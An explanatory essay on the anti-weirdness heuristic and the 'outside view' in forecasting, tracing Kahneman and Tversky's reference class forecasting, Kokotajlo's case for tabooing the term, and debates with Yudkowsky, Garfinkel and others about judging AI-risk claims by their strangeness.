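# The anti-weirdness heuristic and its use as an "outside view" in debates about AI

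## The outside view, and how judging claims by their strangeness came to share its name

The anti-weirdness heuristic is the habit of giving a claim a lower probability because it sounds strange. *Taboo "Outside View"*, a 2021 essay on forecasting by Daniel Kokotajlo, published by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, uses that name and gives the example of someone who asks how sure we are about all this talk of AI when it sounds like "science fiction or doomsday cult material". This person doubts the conclusion because it sounds odd, without having found a flaw in any argument about AI. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had described the similar absurdity heuristic, by which people judge a claim improbable because it is not typical of what they know.

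Kokotajlo cared less about whether the heuristic works than about its name. He had noticed that people often called it "the outside view", a term from the psychology of forecasting with respectable experiments behind it. The benefit the heuristic gets from that name depends on what the term originally meant.

### Forecasting from the record

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster may have. A publisher guessing the sales of a new novel knows something about its author, style and plot, which is "singular" information, and also knows how novels in general sell, which is "distributional" information. Kahneman and Tversky called working from the first an "internal approach" and working from the second an "external approach". Dan Lovallo recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that he and Daniel Kahneman coined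 the current names, "inside view" and "outside view", around 1993. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed the inside view for overly optimistic forecasts.

Kokotajlo quotes a narrow definition of the outside view from the paper he takes to be the concept's source. The outside view "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand" and uses the statistics of "a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". Those past cases are the reference class, and the share of them that turned out a given way is the base rate. Reference class forecasting means estimating an event's probability from the base rate. The inside view is the ordinary way of thinking about a project, in which one lists the steps, imagines how each will go, and adds up the time.

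Kahneman's favourite example comes from his own work on a textbook. As he tells it in McKinsey Quarterly, a colleague, Seymour Fox, compared the team with others that had tried something similar. About 40 percent of those had failed to finish, and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team's own forecasts were "not even close". Kahneman attributes the outside forecast's accuracy to a fluke, and claims only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

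Better evidence comes from experiments on the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In a study of Christmas shopping by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (2002), in *Inside the Planning Fallacy*, one group described in detail where, when and how they would shop. On average, they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, which only said when it expected to finish, gave an average of four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Students likewise expected to finish assignments ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers asked when they had usually finished such work, they said one day before the deadline, so their own experience would have given them an accurate forecast.

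The shopping result shows that dwelling on a plan can make a forecast worse. It does not quite show that consulting the record makes one better, since nobody told the second group to think about past Christmases. An earlier series of experiments, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), comes closer to showing this. In one, 37 psychology students predicted when they would hand in their theses. Their average best guess was 33.9 days, and the average actual time was 55.5. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as it could, their average guess was 48.6. In a later experiment, the researchers had people connect their relevant past experience to the forecast, and the optimism disappeared.

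The thesis study also gives some support to the inside view. Students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and outcome. Their knowledge of their own projects put them in roughly the right order, although their forecasts were too early overall. Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a procedure that uses both kinds of knowledge. The forecaster finds the average for the reference class, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, and then moves that estimate toward the average, by more when such outcomes are less predictable. An editor forecasting a manuscript's sales should use the average if editors' impressions have no relation to sales, and should match the forecast to the impression only if sales are perfectly predictable.

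These examples all concern theses, shopping and building projects, where the next case is much like the last. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, report that reference class forecasting has also reduced overruns in large construction projects, but say it suits the "relatively rare" situations in which a class of comparable projects is easy to identify. Kahneman and Tversky noted that for some problems, such as predicting when someone will find a cure for leukemia, there is little or no relevant record, so the expert has only the details of the case to go on. As a partial solution, they suggested comparing the percentages by which new technologies overran their budgets, which may be quite comparable even when the technologies are too different for a meaningful comparison of their costs.

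### Kokotajlo's case against the term

Kokotajlo opens with a remark he had heard, that anyone trying to understand an AGI "takeoff" must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen one. AGI is artificial intelligence with general abilities at the human level or above, and a takeoff is a rapid climb in such a system's abilities. He thought the remark was exactly backwards, because an outside view in the original sense would need a set of past takeoffs to draw on.

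He then lists what he had heard people do in the term's name. Reference class forecasting is there, and so are:

- extrapolating a trend
- averaging several methods, with weights set by intuition
- correcting for a bias
- deferring to experts, markets or conventional wisdom
- appealing to a low prior, the probability a claim has before the evidence under discussion counts
- the anti-weirdness heuristic

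A parallel list for "inside view" is just as mixed. One item, Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive, is on both.

The experiments, and the forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made famous, support reference class forecasting. They don't show whether an intuitive aversion to strange ideas is a reliable guide to the truth. Yet a person who says that "on the outside view, X seems unlikely" sounds as if they have data. Sometimes they do. Kokotajlo mentions four reference classes that Tom Davidson had assembled for transformative AI. At other times, Kokotajlo asked what the speaker meant and found only the anti-weirdness heuristic. He argues that the untested methods "illicitly" gain credibility by sharing a name with the tested one.

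He considered campaigning for the original meaning but decided against it. Instead, he proposes that people "taboo" both terms, meaning that they stop using them and name the method they are using. Someone using a reference class should say so, as should someone deferring to the markets. Someone who finds talk of AI too strange to believe should say, "The anti-weirdness heuristic is screaming at me here."

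Kokotajlo estimates that "only 20%" of uses of "outside view" involve reference classes. He did not count uses; he compiled his lists from what he calls fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people, mostly those he happened to talk to. The figure does not have to be right for his argument to work, as long as there are a fair number of cases in which no reference class exists. Other writers had also noticed that the term's meaning had drifted. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, records two further senses: considering other people's views alongside one's own reasoning, and looking at a person's situation from the third person.

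People who want to sound rigorous can misuse better labels as easily as they can misuse "outside view". After Yudkowsky objected that people present loose analogies as reference class forecasting, Kokotajlo added a note to his list explaining that a real reference class needs a larger sample and closer similarity than an analogy does.

None of this is an argument against the heuristic itself. Kokotajlo writes that every tool on his two lists, "even the anti-weirdness heuristic," suits some situations.

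### Is misuse a reason to drop the term?

LessWrong, a forum for writing about reasoning and AI, also carried the essay, and Alex Altair reviewed it negatively in the forum's later review of posts from 2021. Altair liked the examples and much of the advice but objected to the word "permanently". People constantly misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", Altair argued, but those words still refer to something real. Altair thought many of the listed uses of "outside view" were perfectly valid, and saw no reason to limit the term to reference class forecasting just because it once meant only that. Altair added that tabooing a word was meant to be a temporary exercise rather than a ban. You set the word aside for a while, recall why you wanted the concept, and see whether the pieces help you think. Altair recalled that people who invoked the slogan had tended to make conversations worse.

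Altair proposed a milder rule: people should consider whether something more specific would do before saying "outside view", and consider asking what others mean when they say it. Kokotajlo called this "very sensible" but stood by the stronger version. He thought the disagreement was about what happens in practice. Some people had told him the slogan helped, while Altair was now reporting harm, and he thought that ideally someone would poll the community. He added that a general term would be worth keeping if it marked a natural category and people shared an understanding of it, but he doubted both.

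Both sides have only anecdotal evidence. Another reviewer on the same page recalled hearing someone cite the essay in conversation, and said the discussion improved immediately. The two rules differ little in practice, because under either one a person who says "outside view" should expect to be asked what they mean. Writers on AI risk were still linking to the essay in 2026, in posts such as *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* and *P(doom) is a Dumb Meme*.

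A third reviewer kept both terms as broad categories, which seems the best defence of them. In this usage, outside-style reasoning means looking for patterns and inside-style reasoning means looking for mechanisms, and neither label implies that the reasoning is good or has scientific support. The anti-weirdness heuristic then fits in the outside category but gains no authority from being there.

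### One sentence, five meanings

The table shows what "outside view" can mean in the sentence "on the outside view, AI takeover is unlikely", where takeover means AI systems seizing control from humans. It gives the original sense first, then the anti-weirdness heuristic and the three items on Kokotajlo's list that people most easily confuse with that heuristic.

| Method | What the speaker means | A question that would reveal it |
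|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Among comparable past cases, few ended in anything like a takeover. | Which cases, and how many ended that way? |
| Anti-weirdness heuristic | The idea sounds like science fiction, and that counts against it. | Would a dull description of the same events change your number? |
| Low prior | The probability was low before any of the arguments came in. | Where did the starting figure come from, and how far have the arguments moved it? |
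| Deference to common opinion | Most people, or most experts, do not expect it. | Whose opinion, and would you change your mind if they did? |
| Bias correction | The people who persuaded me lean toward this belief, so I shade my estimate down. | Which bias, how large, and does another one pull the other way? |

Deference and the anti-weirdness heuristic usually agree, since a claim that few respected people hold tends to sound odd. They disagree about quantum mechanics, which physicists accept despite its extreme strangeness. On AI takeover, the answer under deference depends on whom one defers to. Kokotajlo's examples of deference include trusting the markets and trusting the people who build AI, which might give different forecasts.

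Bias correction adjusts an estimate for the likely biases of the people who hold a belief. In Kokotajlo's example, a person reasons that the community around him selects for people who think AI is a big deal, so he moves his estimate of when AGI will arrive to a later date. The same reasoning would apply if the community's belief were ordinary. Kokotajlo does not dismiss the technique, but he points out that the person picks the size of the correction by intuition and ignores any biases that run the other way. In the planning experiments, the correction was an outside view because its size came from the record of past cases.

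A low prior is the hardest of the three to tell apart from the heuristic, because calling a probability a prior specifies when it enters the reasoning but not where it came from. Kahneman and Tversky made the same point in 1977 when they distinguished distributional data, which are defined by the kind of information they contain, from priors, which are defined by the order in which information arrives. So a prior can rest on a reference class, a model, or a feeling that the claim is strange. In the last case the heuristic has supplied the prior, and the two overlap completely.

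The outside view and judging a claim by its strangeness also differ once the arguments have been considered. Suppose someone starts at 1 percent because a claim sounds bizarre, then meets evidence that is 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds go from 1 to 99 up to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 percent. If that person then cuts the 17 percent to 2 because it seems too wild to believe, they have counted the claim's strangeness twice.

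## When strangeness is evidence against a claim, and when it misleads

Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) describes the absurdity heuristic as the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, by which people judge how likely a thing is to belong to a class by how much it resembles that class. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) illustrates the representativeness heuristic with Steve, a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail. People judge the chance that Steve is a librarian by how well he matches their idea of one. With the absurdity heuristic, people think a thing is unlikely to belong to a class because it does not resemble that class. Yudkowsky's examples of events that seem improbable for this reason are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, machines thinking and dead people coming back to life.

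This similarity is a problem for anyone who calls the heuristic an outside view, because an outside view relies on base rates and people who judge by resemblance tend to ignore them. Farmers far outnumber librarians, which should affect a guess about Steve's job however well he fits the librarian stereotype. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group knew that 70 of the 100 people were engineers, and the other knew that only 30 were. Both groups gave essentially the same answers. Without a sketch, they used the base rate correctly, but even an uninformative sketch led them to ignore it and say 50 percent. Someone who rejects a claim as untypical may be doing the same thing, reacting to a description without asking how often such claims come true.

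### How the heuristic becomes a bias

Yudkowsky thought the heuristic was sometimes sound. For example, nearly all objects fall down, so a story about one that fell up is probably false. He used the term "absurdity bias" only for cases where the heuristic fails, and described three conditions that cause it to fail.

Strangeness can mislead when we know the underlying laws. A rising helium balloon looks absurd to someone who knows only that things fall. But a person who understands why things fall can calculate how fast the balloon will rise, and should trust the calculation. Yudkowsky adds the case of Lee de Forest, whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for selling stock in the Radio Telephone Company. De Forest had said it would be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic "before many years", and his accusers called such statements absurd. A page of predictions in the Ladies'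 Home Journal had already promised in 1900 that wireless telephone circuits would "span the world".

The heuristic also misleads people who have good abstract evidence and ignore it. Yudkowsky's example is the finding that extra spending on medicine, at the margin, has no net effect on health. People reject this because everyone knows that medicine cures. The example depends on the studies behind it, which he takes as given. If they were weak, a lifetime of seeing medicine work would be a sensible reason to doubt them. So the heuristic misleads in this way only when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh ordinary experience, and people can disagree about whether it is.

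The remaining condition is that the surface regularities do not last through the forecast period. Yudkowsky thinks they usually don't, because the world's surface rules are unstable over fifty years. In a follow-up essay, *Why is the Future So Absurd?*, he explains why people fail to expect this. Hindsight makes past changes look like obvious steps toward the normal present, and people find it hard to imagine changes larger than those they have already encountered. A commenter on the original essay pointed out that he had skipped the interesting question of which features of the world are stable, and for how long. The 1900 predictions, for example, included cars replacing horses and the letters C, X and Q dropping out of the alphabet. Both broke a familiar regularity, so knowing that some regularities will break does not help much in choosing between them.

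Yudkowsky limited his own argument by noting that much of what happened in the 20th century would have seemed absurd in the 19th, but as far as we know none of it broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. The correction is fair, but it doesn't change the main point. A perpetual motion machine and a thinking machine may both sound ridiculous, but only the perpetual motion machine conflicts with a well-tested law. That conflict is the reason to reject it, and its strangeness is no further evidence against it.

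### Would "I don't know" have been better?

Yudkowsky ends with a much bolder claim, that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has "done worse than maximum entropy". If he is right, people would have made better forecasts by admitting they didn't know and giving every possible outcome the same probability, which is 50 percent on a yes-or-no question.

One commenter objected that the heuristic looks terrible if you examine only the absurd things that happened, because they are "a highly self-selected sample". A fair test would also include all the strange predictions people made in 1900 that came to nothing.

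Which of them is right depends on how many strange claims come true and how confidently the sceptic rejects them. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus describes a way to quantify this, the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and all others are negative. Someone who gives an event a 1 percent chance scores about −0.01 if it doesn't happen and −4.6 if it does. Someone who gives it 50 percent scores −0.69 either way.

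Suppose ten claims sound absurd and one of them comes true. A person who gave each of them 1 percent has a total of about −4.7. A person who said 50 percent every time has −6.9, so the sceptic wins. If two of the ten come true, the sceptic drops to −9.3 and loses. To find the exact crossing point, call the share that comes true q and set the two average scores equal:

q × ln(0.01) + (1 − q) × ln(0.99) = ln(0.5)

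The solution is q = 0.149, or about 15 percent. Here is the same calculation for other levels of scepticism:

| Probability given to every absurd-sounding claim | Score when a claim is false | Score when a claim is true | Does worse than 50% if more than this share come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.11 | −2.30 | 26.8% |
| 1% | −0.01 | −4.61 | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | −0.001 | −6.91 | 10.0% |

Yudkowsky is right about people who rule an outcome out completely. Giving 0 percent to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no number of correct dismissals can make up for that. Against a sceptic who says 1 percent, his answer of 50 percent scores better only if more than about one in seven absurd claims come true, which is a high rate. Fifty percent is also a generous version of "I don't know". On a question with 100 possible answers, an even spread gives each answer 1 percent, so someone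 who admits ignorance and someone who calls a particular answer absurd can both give it 1 percent.

Is one in seven realistic? The same commenter remembered a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half were right or nearly right. If those predictions sounded absurd at the time, the list supports Yudkowsky's position more than the commenter's. It may have been John Elfreth Watkins's list in the Ladies' Home Journal, which has 28 entries and opens with a warning that its prophecies "will seem strange, almost impossible". BBC News' *Ten 100-year predictions that came true* credits Watkins with ten successes, or roughly 36 percent, though many entries contain several predictions and the BBC was looking for hits. The entries include photographs sent by telegraph from any distance and strawberries as large as apples.

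A later list, published in 1967 by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, did better. It contained 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half had arrived in time, although about 80 percent of those in computers and communication had. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, estimates that about 45 percent of the full list had arrived. He thinks Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 percent, which would make them far too confident. Even so, a sceptic who gave every item a 1 percent chance would have scored worse than a believer who gave every item 90 percent, with an average log score of −2.1 against −1.3.

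Both lists are well above the 15 percent threshold, but neither is a sample of absurd claims in general. Watkins says he asked leading scientists and scholars about their own fields, and Kahn and Wiener picked what they thought likely. The lists are therefore evidence against assigning a flat 1 percent to strange claims that informed people endorse, but they provide little evidence about those that no informed person endorses.

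They don't show that strangeness is worthless as evidence either. The worst-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list include human hibernation for months or years, while one of the best-rated is the pervasive use of computers in business. The failures sound much odder than the successes to a modern reader, but that may be hindsight, since computers in offices are now ordinary. As Muehlhauser notes, nobody polled experts in 1967 on how likely each item seemed, so we can't tell how surprising the successes would have been.

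### Mild discounts and flat dismissals

The commenter later returned to the argument and thought that people were using "absurd" in two senses. It can mean that a claim seems implausible on the surface, which might lower its probability a little. It can also mean that the claim's probability is below 1 percent, or even below 0.1 percent. The commenter defended the first use, and agreed with Yudkowsky that surface implausibility alone never justifies assigning such a low probability to a prediction about the distant future.

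The scores support separating a mild discount from a flat dismissal. In the example where one claim in ten comes true, the person who says 1 percent beats the person who says 50, but someone who says 10 percent beats both, with a total of about −3.3. As a blanket answer, 10 percent is better than 1 percent whenever more than about 4 percent of the claims come true. Showing that strange-sounding claims come true less often than ordinary ones is enough to defend a mild discount, but defending a flat dismissal requires showing that they almost never come true, or finding something specifically wrong with the claim, such as a conflict with a known law.

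### Scott Alexander's defence

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022) that people can't do without the heuristic, though the discussion so far has assumed they could. He had written a post making fun of Neom, a Saudi building project that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. His main argument was that this was absurd. A reader objected that many true things have sounded absurd, including some that Alexander believes.

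Alexander replied by imagining a more careful argument. Suppose he had calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. That would show the plan to be unworkable only if the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could study Saudi construction costs, but then he would be assuming that the Saudis haven't secretly developed far better building technology. His only argument against that is that it would be absurd. However far he takes the argument, he still relies on some premise because denying it seems too silly to consider.

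So nobody can give up absurdity judgments entirely, but some are much safer than others. "There is no secret Saudi construction technology" is a narrower claim than "Neom is silly", and an opponent can see exactly what would refute it. Each step down the chain tends to replace a general impression with something more specific. The argument therefore supports relying on absurdity somewhere, but it doesn't settle whether to stop at the first reaction to a claim.

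Alexander's answer for writing is to stop at the first level that the audience accepts. If he is describing Neom to readers who already think it is a bad idea, he can call it absurd and move on. Settling a dispute takes more than that. When he was young, a friend recommended a book of pseudoscientific studies of extrasensory perception. He looked for rebuttals but found sceptics who only laughed at the idea, which didn't help him understand what was wrong with the studies. He also worries about mocking Neom to readers who already doubt it, because they might treat his mockery as extra evidence when he has put little thought into it.

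A person thinking alone has no audience to set the level. Alexander says Yudkowsky's three conditions are correct but mostly help when someone else has already supplied the facts that contradict your intuition. For deciding when to go and look for such facts, he offers what he calls parts of "a mediocre answer":

- Practise making predictions and check the results. If things you give a 1 percent chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing claims too early.
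- Re-examine a dismissal when someone you trust asks you to and brings evidence.
- Every so often, investigate something thoroughly even though you feel sure of it. If enough people do this, someone will catch the mistakes.
- Ask why the claim came to your attention at all.

Prediction practice is the easiest of these to measure, but it works best on questions that resolve soon. A good record of predicting elections a year ahead is weak evidence that someone's sense of the absurd will be reliable over fifty years, by which time, according to Yudkowsky, the surface rules will have changed.

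The last suggestion helps to explain the results from the old lists of predictions. If you pick the number 282,058 for no reason, you can dismiss the idea that a random draw from a million will produce it. Neom deserves more thought because the Saudi government has put $500 billion behind it, and a sceptic has to explain why a government would do that for an obviously absurd plan. Alexander thinks the explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to disagree with him. But he hates Bulverism, the practice of explaining why someone holds a belief instead of showing that it is false, and he admits that his explanation is close to it. You can nearly always invent a discreditable motive for a belief, so such a motive should count for little unless there is independent evidence for it.

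### The cost of saying strange things

In *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely* (2014), Peter Hurford discusses how voicing strange claims affects a person's credibility, which is a separate question from whether the claims are true. Hurford observes that people take weird opinions less seriously, and that one weird opinion makes a person's other opinions seem weird too. Hurford therefore advises treating weirdness as a currency in limited supply. Someone who urges their friends to give away half their income, become vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen after death and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance. Hurford guesses that they would do better to pick one, but says that the evidence for the whole idea is not very strong.

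This advice doesn't make any of those ideas less likely to be true. Hurford would avoid bringing up open borders in some conversations "even though it is really important". Commenters on the essay worried that readers would confuse how weird an idea seems with whether it is true, since people who care a lot about seeming normal are rarely the best judges of truth. Hurford replied that the advice was for advocacy and that the essay should have said so. Others disputed that there is a fixed limit on how weird you can be. One suggested that you can be as weird as you like, but people pay less attention the weirder you get, and another noted that some audiences prefer unorthodox people. In 2022 Hurford wrote that the effective altruism movement had gained enough credibility to be weird, and that its weirdness was now an asset.

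The social penalty for stating a strange claim can still indirectly distort judgments about whether it is true. If people who believe the claim keep quiet to protect their reputations, it will seem to have fewer supporters than it does. Listeners who count that silence as evidence against the claim are judging it partly by how embarrassing it is to say.

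## Whether "weird claims are usually false" is a real reference class

Kokotajlo complained that people pass the anti-weirdness heuristic off as something more rigorous. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, replied on the EA Forum that the heuristic fits even the original meaning of "outside view". He argued that the reference class is weird-sounding claims, most of which are false.

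In Garfinkel's example, a stranger on the street hands you a flyer saying that the US government has found a way to treat cancer with entangled particles, but that political elites are hoarding the particles. You decide at once that this is almost certainly false, because the claim is very weird and virtually all very weird claims on random flyers are wrong. You reach this conclusion without thinking about quantum mechanics or whether anyone could keep such a secret.

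This argument has three premises: weird-sounding claims form a class, most members of the class are false, and this claim is a member. If all three hold and you know nothing else, the claim is probably false. A student reasons the same way when she expects to finish an essay a day before the deadline because she usually does.

Garfinkel conceded that participants in Tetlock's forecasting studies probably almost never used this reference class. A forecaster would hardly argue that there will be no coup in Venezuela because a coup sounds weird and most weird-sounding claims are false. He still thought the studies were somewhat relevant because, as he reads them, people who predict complex social events from their own causal models often do so badly that even a fairly unreliable outside method would be an improvement. This is a good reason to put less trust in an elaborate argument about AI,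 but it does little to justify a probability near zero, because finding out that a model is unreliable only shows people that they know less than they thought.

Garfinkel offered the flyer in response to Kokotajlo's objection that if reference class forecasting means what Tetlock studied, it "really shouldn't include the anti-weirdness heuristic". Kokotajlo's essay had granted that intuition is often unconscious pattern-matching, which is arguably a sort of reference class forecasting, but he thought you could find such patterns almost anywhere if you looked loosely enough. Earlier in the exchange, he had also asked for evidence that intellectuals underrate the methods on his list. Garfinkel defended the heuristic but didn't suggest that people use it too little. He said that most public intellectuals barely use any of the listed methods, "with the exception of the anti-weirdness heuristic".

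Garfinkel is right about the form of the argument. Whether it deserves the credibility of the forecasting experiments depends on the premises.

### Draws from the same bag

Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, predicted that people who stopped saying "outside view" would just call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting". Under the test he proposed, the speaker is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than those members differ from each other. He wrote that the experiments supporting the outside view all involve new draws from "the same bag", such as how late you will be with Christmas presents this year, given how late you were in previous years.

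Another commenter thought this was a difference of degree. Even with Christmas presents, you have to decide whether the reference class is the last ten years, every year since you became an adult, or your whole life. The commenter admitted that this is much easier than choosing any reference class for AI.

The flyer about entangled particles passes Yudkowsky's test because it is no odder than other flyers about suppressed cures, which are much alike. They describe a miracle treatment and a powerful group hiding it, and they give no data. But the class that justifies throwing the flyer away is "secret cures on street flyers", which is far narrower than "weird claims".

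The argument that AI systems more capable than humans could seize control from them fits poorly in the class of failed prophecies of the end of the world. Many of those prophecies came from a religious leader, relied on a revelation and set a date. The AI argument has none of these features, and it describes a mechanism that critics can examine. The comparison may still be worth making, but as an analogy rather than as a reference class.

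If the class is weird claims in general, the AI argument passes the test, but so would almost anything. Perpetual motion, alien abduction, quantum mechanics and the return of the dead have so little in common that a new claim could hardly differ from them more than they differ from each other. Anyone can therefore pass the test by choosing a broad enough class, but the base rate of such a class is not much use, just as the average lifespan of animals is a poor guide to how long a tortoise will live. Yudkowsky had closed this loophole in an earlier post by requiring that similar forces be at work in every case. That holds for a student whose same habits cause each delay, but no common cause makes perpetual motion machines fail and stories of alien abduction false.

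### Who decides what is weird, and has anyone counted?

How weird a claim sounds depends on who is listening, whereas two people with the same calendar will agree on whether an essay was late. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. The survey didn't measure what sounded weird to them, and the cause could run either way, since people who find the idea silly are unlikely to read about it. But if a claim stops sounding weird to someone after a month of reading, it has left the reference class even though nothing in the world has changed.

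Hindsight also distorts the class. Hardly anyone now finds it strange that continents move, so someone who builds the class from claims that sound weird today will leave out successes like that one and find that weird claims are nearly always false.

Nobody in the exchange counted how often weird claims turn out to be false. The closest thing to such a count comes from psychology, where the Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, repeated 100 studies from three journals to see whether the results held up. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the repeats did. This is a proper reference class, with a rule for what belongs in it and a rate that anyone can check.

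*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* used replication data to test what predicts successful replication, including how surprising the original finding was rated. More surprising findings replicated less often, but the evidence was weak. The estimated effect was clearly negative, yet a Bayesian comparison slightly favoured no relationship (by about 1.6 to 1). So a reader may be justified in trusting a surprising psychology paper somewhat less than a dull one. This is a modest reduction in trust within a class where about a third of results hold up, far from the near-certainty with which people throw away flyers.

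### How the source changes the class

Garfinkel's reference class was weird claims on random flyers, and the source matters as much as the weirdness. If a leading medical journal published the same cancer treatment with data from a large trial, it would sound just as strange, but few readers would dismiss it.

Some of the people who warn about AI are prominent experts in the field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a treaty, cites several. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of something going badly wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction,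 if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The paper selected these figures to support its case, and the experts could all be wrong. But the relevant reference class is now something like "strange warnings that a large minority of the field takes seriously", and nobody has counted how often those come true either.

A claim's source can also be a reason to think it less likely. Garfinkel, who posts on the EA Forum as bmg, later argued that Yudkowsky's early predictions suggest a bias toward drama and overconfidence. As a young man, Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Someone objected that this prediction belonged in the same class as a typically dumb high school essay. Garfinkel disagreed, because people who write dumb essays don't usually found an organisation and spend years acting on them. He also admitted cherry-picking his examples,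 so they are weak evidence of how often Yudkowsky was wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much is at stake in choosing a class. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the evidence for a weird claim multiplies its odds by 20:

- If 1 in 10,000 claims of this kind is true, the odds go from 1 to 9,999 up to 20 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 0.2 percent.
- If 1 in 20 is true, the odds go from 1 to 19 up to 20 to 19, which is about 51 percent.

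Two people can agree completely about the evidence and still end up this far apart. Moving the claim from the bad class to the good one multiplies its odds by about 526, while the evidence multiplies them by only 20. So most of the disagreement is about which class the claim belongs to, and people who use the heuristic seldom defend their choice.

Believers can also go wrong here, by counting expert endorsement twice. If they use it to put a claim in the better class, they can't use it again as part of the 20.

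### Reference class tennis

Reference class tennis is an exchange in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that suits its own conclusion. Scott Alexander gives an example in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. One player counts roughly a hundred big inventions since people began to farm, notes that humanity survived them all, and puts the base rate of extinction at about 0 percent. The other says the base rate is about 100 percent, because a sapient species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, as when *Homo habilis* gave way to *Homo erectus*, and the successor wiped out its predecessor each time.

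Neither class fits AI well, because *Homo habilis* didn't design *Homo erectus* and no past invention could make its own plans. The 0 percent rate for inventions is also less reassuring than it looks, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it. Alexander, who wasn't arguing for 100 percent, meant that you have to justify choosing one base rate over another, which is just as hard as thinking about the question in any other way.

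Yudkowsky had used the name years earlier in a LessWrong argument about the singularity, a sudden transformation of the world by machine intelligence. A user called taw had put the singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", which taw said had a success rate of 0 percent. The economist Robin Hanson compared the singularity to past jumps in economic growth, such as the one after the invention of agriculture, and predicted an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which suggest that anyone expecting business as usual will look far too cautious. He pointed out that whatever happens, one of the three will be able to claim afterwards that he chose the right class.

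The same problem arises outside AI. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) argued that dictatorship is more likely than not to return as the normal form of government. A commenter asked about hunter-gatherers, who some anthropologists believe mostly governed themselves as equals. If they did, autocracy is the exception in human history. Narrowing the reference class to industrialised states would also change the forecast. Garfinkel later said he had arguably relied too heavily on one way of defining the class.

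Even so, Garfinkel didn't think reference class tennis was a fatal objection. Forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments seem to have managed despite having a great many reference classes to choose from for any political event. He called this "at least a little bit of positive evidence", but acknowledged that other questions might allow far more freedom of choice.

Good forecasters have done less well on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests run from 2021 to 2023 by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which people predicted AI systems' scores on standard tests. AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments) both guessed too low, and the superforecasters missed by the widest margins. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the superforecasters were still guessing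 too low.

A larger tournament had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, using 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. But participants underestimated AI progress, "especially superforecasters", as the institute put it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

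These results weaken Garfinkel's reply, but they don't refute it. Nobody has shown that the superforecasters chose bad reference classes, let alone that they found fast progress too weird to believe. Someone can also underestimate AI's test scores and still be right about whether AI is dangerous.

### What the speaker would have to supply

Garfinkel gave a better example of an outside view later in the same exchange. Some people had argued that AI reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached the processing power of an insect's brain. They inferred that human-level AI should arrive when computers match the processing power of a human brain, perhaps soon. Garfinkel pointed out that clever people had judged AI to be at insect level before. The roboticist Hans Moravec did so in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that AI had reached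 that level in the 1970s. Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, built a research programme in the 1990s around going from insect-level to human-level intelligence.

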